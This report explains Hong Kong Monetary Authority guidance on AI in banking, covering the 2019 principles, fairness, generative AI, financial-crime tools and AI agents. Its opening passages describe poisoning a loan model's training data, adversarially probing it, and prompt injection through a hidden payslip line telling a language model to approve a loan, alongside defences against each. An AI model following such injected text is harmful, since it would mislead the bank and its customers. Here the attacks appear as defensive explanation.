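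A criminal group could poison the loan model by taking out many small loans in the names of supposed employees of a fake company and repaying them all on time. After the next retraining, the model would rate that company's staff as safe borrowers, and the group could take out large loans and disappear. In an adversarial attack, a dishonest broker could submit the same application many times with small changes until it passed, then use the same combination of answers for other clients. An ordinary firewall would not stop either attack, because both use the bank's normal application form. The bank can make both harder by verifying employers and incomes, looking for unusual clusters in new training data and limiting repeat applications.

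Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that the model reads. A payslip could contain a line in tiny print telling the model to recommend approving the loan. In the sandbox report, the HKMA lists defences that include strictly separating the bank's instructions from outside text, screening inputs with a second model, and automatically rejecting outputs in an unexpected format. None would reliably catch every attack, so it is safer not to let the model approve loans.

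The HKMA's circular of 2 June 2026 on cyber threats deals with a different danger, attackers who use AI against a bank's ordinary systems. The HKMA warned that the most advanced models can independently find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that have no fix yet, and that attackers now need less human expertise. It told banks to reassess their own and their suppliers' defences, and to review their plans for responding to and recovering from a successful attack.

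The HKMA also recommends, but does not require, secure tertiary data backup, which is an extra copy of essential data for use after a destructive attack. It asked banks without one to reconsider. For the loan model, such an attack would be harder to handle than a rise in defaults, because the bank would lose both the model and the old scorecard if they run on the same servers. It would then need a copy of the scorecard stored elsewhere, or underwriters who can work from paper rules.

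The HKMA is setting up a task force to share information about AI-driven cyber risks. It is also developing a Cyber Resilience Testing Framework with the banking industry, which banks will use to test how they respond to and recover from a breach. The HKMA planned a first run with selected institutions for late 2026.

### Can a bank explain a large language model?

The loan model turns a fixed list of details into one number. A large language model is much harder to explain because it has billions of parameters and generates each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that even a model with public weights remains hard to predict. They also note the irony that explainability matters most for the models that lack it, because a lack of explainability makes a model riskier and rules on model risk usually require more scrutiny of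 riskier models.

One bank in the sandbox trained a model to assess small businesses for loans and write out its reasoning. In the HKMA's example, the output lists revenue of HK$15 million (above the required HK$10 million), a debt coverage ratio of 1.4 (above the minimum of 1.2) and no warning signs in the transactions, followed by a recommendation to approve the loan. Other sandbox banks built chatbots that cite the document and paragraph behind each answer.

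The HKMA calls these "glass-box" strategies, but the name overstates how transparent they are. The model also generates the written reasoning, which may not describe how it reached its recommendation. The reasoning is still useful because a loan officer can check the revenue and the ratio against the company's accounts. If those figures are right and the bank's rules are sound, the bank has good reasons for the loan, however the model reached its recommendation.

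The model's reasoning may omit something that influenced the result, such as the owner's name. The bank can check for this by changing only the name and comparing the results. A bank in the sandbox tested its chatbot for bias this way, using pairs of questions that differed in one personal characteristic.

For a language model that drafts credit assessments, the bank can therefore explain some things to each person who asks, but not everything:

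| Who asks | What the bank can explain | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | The facts and lending rules that justify the decision | Whether something else influenced the draft |
| The loan officer | Which document supports each statement | Why the model left a fact out |
| The validator | How often the model errs, and how its output changes with the input | What inside the model causes the errors |
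| The board and the HKMA | What the bank allows the model to do, and who checks it | How it will behave in situations nobody has tested |

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US guidance accepts that banks that cannot inspect a supplier's model may have to rely more on testing how its outputs respond to inputs and on comparing it with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and requires a bank to consider a supplier's model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour allowing complex models that perform better but are less explainable, provided there are adequate safeguards.

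The 2019 circular gives some reason to think that testing alone is not enough, though it does not settle the matter. The HKMA made explainability (principle 3) and validation separate principles, and principle 3 would add nothing if good test results satisfied both. Test results also do not explain individual decisions, so an applicant who is told that the model is right 96% of the time still does not know why the bank refused them.

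A proportionate approach still allows banks to use language models. Thorough testing and traceable statements should be enough for drafts that a loan officer checks, but probably not for automatic refusals. For those, the bank could use the language model only to extract incomes and debts from documents, and let the loan model decide, because the bank can explain that model better. One sandbox bank divided its work on fraud reports in a similar way, using generative AI to extract the data because it gave more consistent results on that narrower task.

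Banks may soon get help judging such systems. Project Noor, which Chu mentioned in her 2026 speech, brings together the HKMA, the BIS Innovation Hub, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. In August 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub described *Project Noor* (2025) as a prototype that supervisors could use to check the transparency, fairness and robustness of banks' models. A year later, the HKMA's chief executive presented it as a toolkit to help the industry assess the reliability and explainability of particular uses of AI. He expected tests in the last quarter of 2026 and a launch in early 2027, as 李 (2026) reported for the news site Metro HK in *金管局夥多國開發AI工具包 下季測試明年推出*.

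The toolkit could be especially useful to small banks that lack specialists. But the BIS Innovation Hub has said that it will not set definitive standards and that banks remain responsible for explaining their models. A bank that runs the toolkit on its loan model must still decide whether the explanation is good enough.

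## How later HKMA guidance builds on the circular

Principles 8 and 10 address the risk that a loan model treats some applicants unfairly or misuses their data, even if it is accurate, well documented and easy to switch off. The HKMA has since developed both principles in separate guidance on how banks treat customers, and has also published papers on financial crime and AI agents. Some of these documents contain new expectations for banks, while others only invite comments.

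### Fairness and personal data

Under principle 8, a bank should make sure that its AI-driven decisions are ethical and fair, and that customers know AI is involved. The loan model can be unfair even if it leaves out a characteristic such as sex. For example, it may give lower scores to people with gaps in employment, which will lower women's scores on average if more women than men have such gaps because they looked after children.

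A higher refusal rate for women may reflect differences in applicants' income or debt, so comparing the default rates of male and female borrowers with similar scores is a more informative test of fairness. A bank that has never made this comparison cannot show that it meets principle 8. Suppose that among borrowers who scored between 600 and 620, just above the cut-off, 6% of the men defaulted but only 3% of the women. The same score then means a lower risk for women, and the bank is probably refusing some women who are safer than men it accepts. The developers could retrain the model to distinguish parental leave from unemployment, and the validator would then repeat the comparison.

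Principle 10 requires banks to comply with privacy law when they use personal data. Under Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, an organisation generally needs people's consent to use their data for a new purpose. Training a loan model on past loan records is arguably close to the original purpose, but using them to predict who will buy insurance would be harder to justify. A typical compliance failure would be leaving a copy of the customer file on a developer's test server, with nobody responsible for it and no deletion date.

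The two principles can conflict. The bank has to know each borrower's sex to compare men with women, but privacy law discourages it from collecting data it does not need. The bank could store this data separately from the model and let only the validators use it.

### The consumer protection circular

The HKMA sent banks a second circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019), four days after the first. Banks had asked for it at a roundtable with the HKMA. In writing it, the HKMA also drew on guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

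People often confuse the two circulars. In the HKMA's *Keynote Speech at “Risk & Compliance Re-imagined” Seminar* (2025), the speaker mentioned "a circular" from 2019 with four guiding principles, which fits only the second. Global Finance's *Hong Kong Bank Regulator Updates GenAI Guidelines* also treats the 2019 guidance as a single set of principles. They differ in several ways:

| | 1 November 2019 | 5 November 2019 |
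|---|---|---|
| HKMA department | Banking supervision | Banking conduct |
| Technology | AI | Big data analytics and AI |
| Main concern | Whether the bank controls its AI | Whether the bank treats customers properly |
| Structure | Twelve principles | Four headings |
| More detailed on | Developers, logs, suppliers, security and suspension | Reviews, explanations to customers and consent |

The first circular covers a model that detects intrusions into the bank's network, but the second hardly applies to it. Both circulars cover the loan model, and in the second the HKMA expressly refers banks to the first.

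The four headings are governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection. Under the first heading, the HKMA repeated that the board is accountable and that there is "no black-box excuse". It added that banks should follow the Code of Banking Practice and the Treat Customers Fairly Charter, as they do for conventional products.

The HKMA's guidance on fairness went beyond discrimination. Banks should not unjustifiably deny anyone basic banking services, and should consider customers' finances and digital literacy. They should also allow staff to intervene when a lending decision is irresponsible, especially where the risk is high. This protects customers from loans they cannot afford to repay.

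The circular adds most for customers who disagree with a decision. They should be able to ask about it and request a review. If they ask, the bank should explain, "where appropriate", what types of data it used and which factors affected the result. The bank therefore need not send reasons with every refusal, but it must be able to provide them.

The HKMA did not describe what a proper review involves. If 300 refused applicants request a review in a year and the bank changes none of the decisions, its reviewers may just be rerunning the model. Reviewers need the authority to overrule the model and should consider evidence that was not among its inputs, such as a new employment contract.

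On privacy, the HKMA asked banks to consider building data protection into a product from the start, and to collect and store as little data as possible for as short a time as possible. It said requests for consent should be easy to understand. It also invited the industry to develop worked examples, which would help banks interpret phrases like "where appropriate".

### Generative AI for customers

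By 2024, banks were experimenting with generative AI, mostly for internal work. The HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data* (2024) covered 28 institutions mainly serving retail customers, of which 75% used or planned to use big data analytics or AI. The share for generative AI was 39%, according to Global Finance, and most of the tools were ready-made products for tasks such as coding and translation.

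The HKMA issued its 2019 principles before generative AI became common in customer service. *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a circular of 19 August 2024, keeps the four headings of the 2019 consumer protection circular and extends the principles under them. An annex reprints the earlier principles.

| Heading | Main additions for generative AI |
|---|---|
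| Governance and accountability | A suitable committee considers the effect on customers. The bank defines what the application may be used for, and keeps a human in the loop in the early stage. |
| Fairness | The bank considers ways to reduce bias, such as representative data. In the early stage, customers can opt out where practicable, or at least request a review. |
| Transparency and disclosure | The bank tells customers that it uses generative AI, for what purpose and with what limitations. |
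| Data privacy and protection | The bank pays regard to the Privacy Commissioner's AI guidance of 2021 and 2024. |

The biggest change from the 2019 circular is that the HKMA now expects banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stage of deploying customer-facing generative AI. A person should keep control of the decision-making process and make sure that outputs are accurate and not misleading. In the 2019 circular, this was one of several ways to limit damage under principle 12.

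This is expensive for a busy chatbot. If it answers 5,000 questions a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each answer, the bank needs about 21 people checking answers for eight hours a day. Starting with a small group of customers would be more practical, as would letting the chatbot draft answers that service staff edit and send.

The HKMA did not say when the early stage ends. A bank should set a criterion before launch, such as fewer than ten serious errors in 2,000 checked answers. Otherwise it will be tempted to end the stage when the checking becomes too expensive. After the stage ends, the 2019 circular still requires monitoring and a way to suspend the chatbot.

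Banks also need to plan for customers who opt out, because a customer who declines to use the chatbot but then waits 40 minutes for an employee does not have much of a choice. Where a bank cannot offer an opt-out, the HKMA accepts a channel for requesting a review, or another measure with the same effect as an opt-out.

The HKMA also encouraged banks to use AI to protect customers, for instance by identifying vulnerable people or warning customers about risky transactions. A bank could use the same information to find people who are easy to persuade, so a clearly defined purpose is important here too.

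In a footnote, the HKMA referred banks to its circular of 1 November 2019 for risk management of AI, "including GenAI". The twelve principles therefore cover generative AI, although the HKMA wrote them before banks used it widely. The HKMA also said in the footnote that it would update the circular from time to time, but it appears not to have published a revised version by early December 2026.

### AI against financial crime

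The HKMA has been more insistent about AI for detecting crime. In September 2024, it launched a plan to promote AI for monitoring suspicious activity, according to *銀行體系穩定*, the banking stability chapter of its 2024 annual report. The government's Digital Policy Office (2026) lists the guidance on such monitoring separately from the 2019 principles.

The HKMA's circular *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime*, dated 22 June 2026, came with a report on how banks of different sizes use AI against financial crime. The report's examples include risk assessments that change as new information arrives, facial watch lists, and the detection of companies whose accounts criminals use to move money. A workshop on AI agents took place the next day.

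The June letter's instructions concern the banks' adoption plans. It sets no new standards for the models and does not mention the 2019 principles. Those principles still apply because the HKMA did not limit them to particular uses of AI.

Facial watch lists show why human review and validation are needed. Suppose a bank compares the photos of 10,000 new customers a month with those of known fraudsters, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand. If it also catches two real fraudsters, ten of its twelve alerts are wrong. If the bank automatically rejected everyone the system flagged, most of the people it turned away would be innocent, so an employee should check each match first. The validator should also test whether false matches are more common in some groups than in others.

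Under the consumer protection circular, banks need not explain to customers how systems against fraud and money laundering reached a decision. This makes sense, since an explanation could help criminals avoid detection. But this exception does not cover the separate expectation that customers can request a review and complain. Laws against tipping off suspects may limit what a bank can tell a customer, but the bank can still check whether it has flagged the wrong person.

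### The sandbox and the ART framework

The HKMA and Cyberport, a government-backed technology hub, launched the generative AI sandbox in August 2024. Under the HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024), the HKMA does not endorse participants, and normal supervisory procedures apply afterwards. The regulators of securities, insurance and pensions have joined an extended version, whose first cohort covers 36 uses at 30 institutions and focuses on AI agents, according to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*.

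The banks-only sandbox had already moved towards agents in its second cohort of 27 uses at 20 banks, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI innovation second cohort of Gen AI Sandbox*. The HKMA (2025) expected all these trials to include robust safety validation. It also encouraged projects in which AI assists the second and third lines of defence, for example by checking another AI system's output.

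On 15 October 2026, the HKMA announced that the technical trials had ended with positive results and that more than 60% of the uses (which would be at least 17 of the 27) explored agentic AI. The same day, it published the ART framework, named after accountability, resilience and trust. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, said the framework should give banks a clear foundation for developing and deploying AI responsibly, according to 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*.

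It is unclear whether the ART framework replaces the 2019 circular, restates it or applies alongside it. 卢's report on the launch does not mention the circular. The headline of Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) uses the word "rules", but Yuen's description of a foundation does not show that the framework is binding.

The launch statements allow only a rough comparison with the 2019 principles. Yuen spoke of combining innovation with clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight. Clear responsibilities correspond to principle 1, and human oversight to one of the controls in principle 12. Resilient operations probably overlap with principles 9, 11 and 12. Trust could include explainability, fairness and privacy (principles 3, 8 and 10), but the word alone is too vague for a bank to act on. Yuen's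 summary has no obvious counterpart to the principles on developers, data quality, validation, records or suppliers, though the framework may still cover them.

### AI agents

An agent needs more supervision than a model that only gives a score. Suppose a bank's agent collects an applicant's documents, works out their income, checks their debts, decides on the loan and pays out the money. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 90% of the time. Checking samples of finished cases may also catch errors too late, after the money has left the bank. The bank could require an employee's approval before payment and log every step instead of only the final decision.

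On 2 November 2026, the HKMA launched Project SAGE (Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement) to study what AI agents could do in finance and what controls they need. An expert group from finance, technology, professional services and academia will help. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) lists personal shopping, corporate treasury work and payments between machines among the possible uses, which the HKMA presented as subjects for study rather than existing services.

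Project SAGE also covers AI agents that customers may soon use to deal with their banks. The 2019 circular hardly touches this subject, since its twelve principles concern AI that a bank uses. If a customer allows an agent to spend up to HK$3,000 on a flight and the agent asks the bank to pay HK$4,500, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what the customer authorised. The HKMA plans to study how to verify both, along with common technical standards and the legal questions.

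At the opening of Hong Kong FinTech Week that day, Paul Chan, the Financial Secretary, said that agents may carry out tasks but financial institutions keep the regulatory responsibility. His statement applies principle 1 to agents. Raymond Chan of the HKMA had made much the same point in January.

The HKMA also published its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026) explains that the discussion paper contains preliminary views and does not create, change or interpret any obligations. The discussion paper's proposals include telling customers about agents, offering them human help and review, ensuring meaningful human oversight, and making actions traceable. EconoTimes reported that in October the HKMA had also raised a registry of important AI agents as a topic for the paper, but not as a requirement.

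The article on the Contestability site summarises graduate student Kerry Thornhill's response to the paper. Thornhill uses a fictional loan application to show what a human review can miss. The applicant, Mei Lau, earns a salary of HK$24,000 a month and another HK$6,000 from a continuing contract for services. The loan requires an income of HK$30,000, and the bank's agent refuses her.

In one version, the agent has mistaken the HK$6,000 for transfers between Lau's own accounts. A reviewer reads her bank statements and contract, corrects the mistake and withdraws the reason for refusal. In the other version, the agent is right, because the bank excludes contracts that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice and hers requires only 30. Lau accepts this but asks why the rule counts the whole payment as zero. The reviewer can confirm the calculation but has no record of the reason for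 the rule.

Thornhill recommends that banks record separately whether they answered the objection, whether the original reason still stands and what they finally decided. The reviewer does not need the power to change the rule, but somebody should be able to explain it. This is a useful addition to the right of review in the consumer protection circular, and documents that meet principle 6 could supply the missing reason. However, the response does not include a trial at a real bank or an estimate of the cost.

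The burden matters most to smaller banks. Lai noted that the industry had welcomed the paper, but that smaller banks might have difficulty with model governance. An agent may combine models and software from several suppliers, and a change to any one of them can alter its behaviour. A small bank may have nobody who can test how they all work together. Proportionality would let the bank apply lighter controls to an agent that schedules meetings, but not to one that pays out loans. The bank may have to wait until it can buy an agent backed by enough evidence, or keep people in charge of the risky steps.

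### Which guidance applies now

A bank should continue to treat the 2019 circular as current. The HKMA relied on it for generative AI in August 2024, and the Digital Policy Office still listed it in January 2026. That list predates the ART framework, so the HKMA could have replaced the circular since then. But nothing in reports of the framework's launch indicates that the HKMA withdrew the circular, and a bank that dropped its controls on the assumption that it had would be taking an unnecessary risk.

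The ART framework concerns AI in banking generally, so a bank should consider it for every system. The other documents depend on what the system does:

| AI system | What to read with the 2019 circular |
|---|---|
| Detects intrusions into the bank's network | The HKMA's 2026 circular on cyber threats |
| Scores loan applications | The consumer protection circular |
| Writes answers to customers | The consumer protection circular and the August 2024 circular |
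| Flags suspicious payments | The guidance on AI against financial crime, and the consumer protection circular if the result affects a customer |
| Handles loan applications as an agent | The consumer protection circular, the August 2024 circular if it uses generative AI, and the discussion paper for possible future expectations |

More guidance may affect the loan model. The HKMA's *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond* included plans for new principles on the responsible and ethical use of "alternative data", which in lending usually means information outside a person's credit history, such as utility payments. Such data could help someone who has never borrowed, but a customer may not expect a late electricity bill to count against a loan application.
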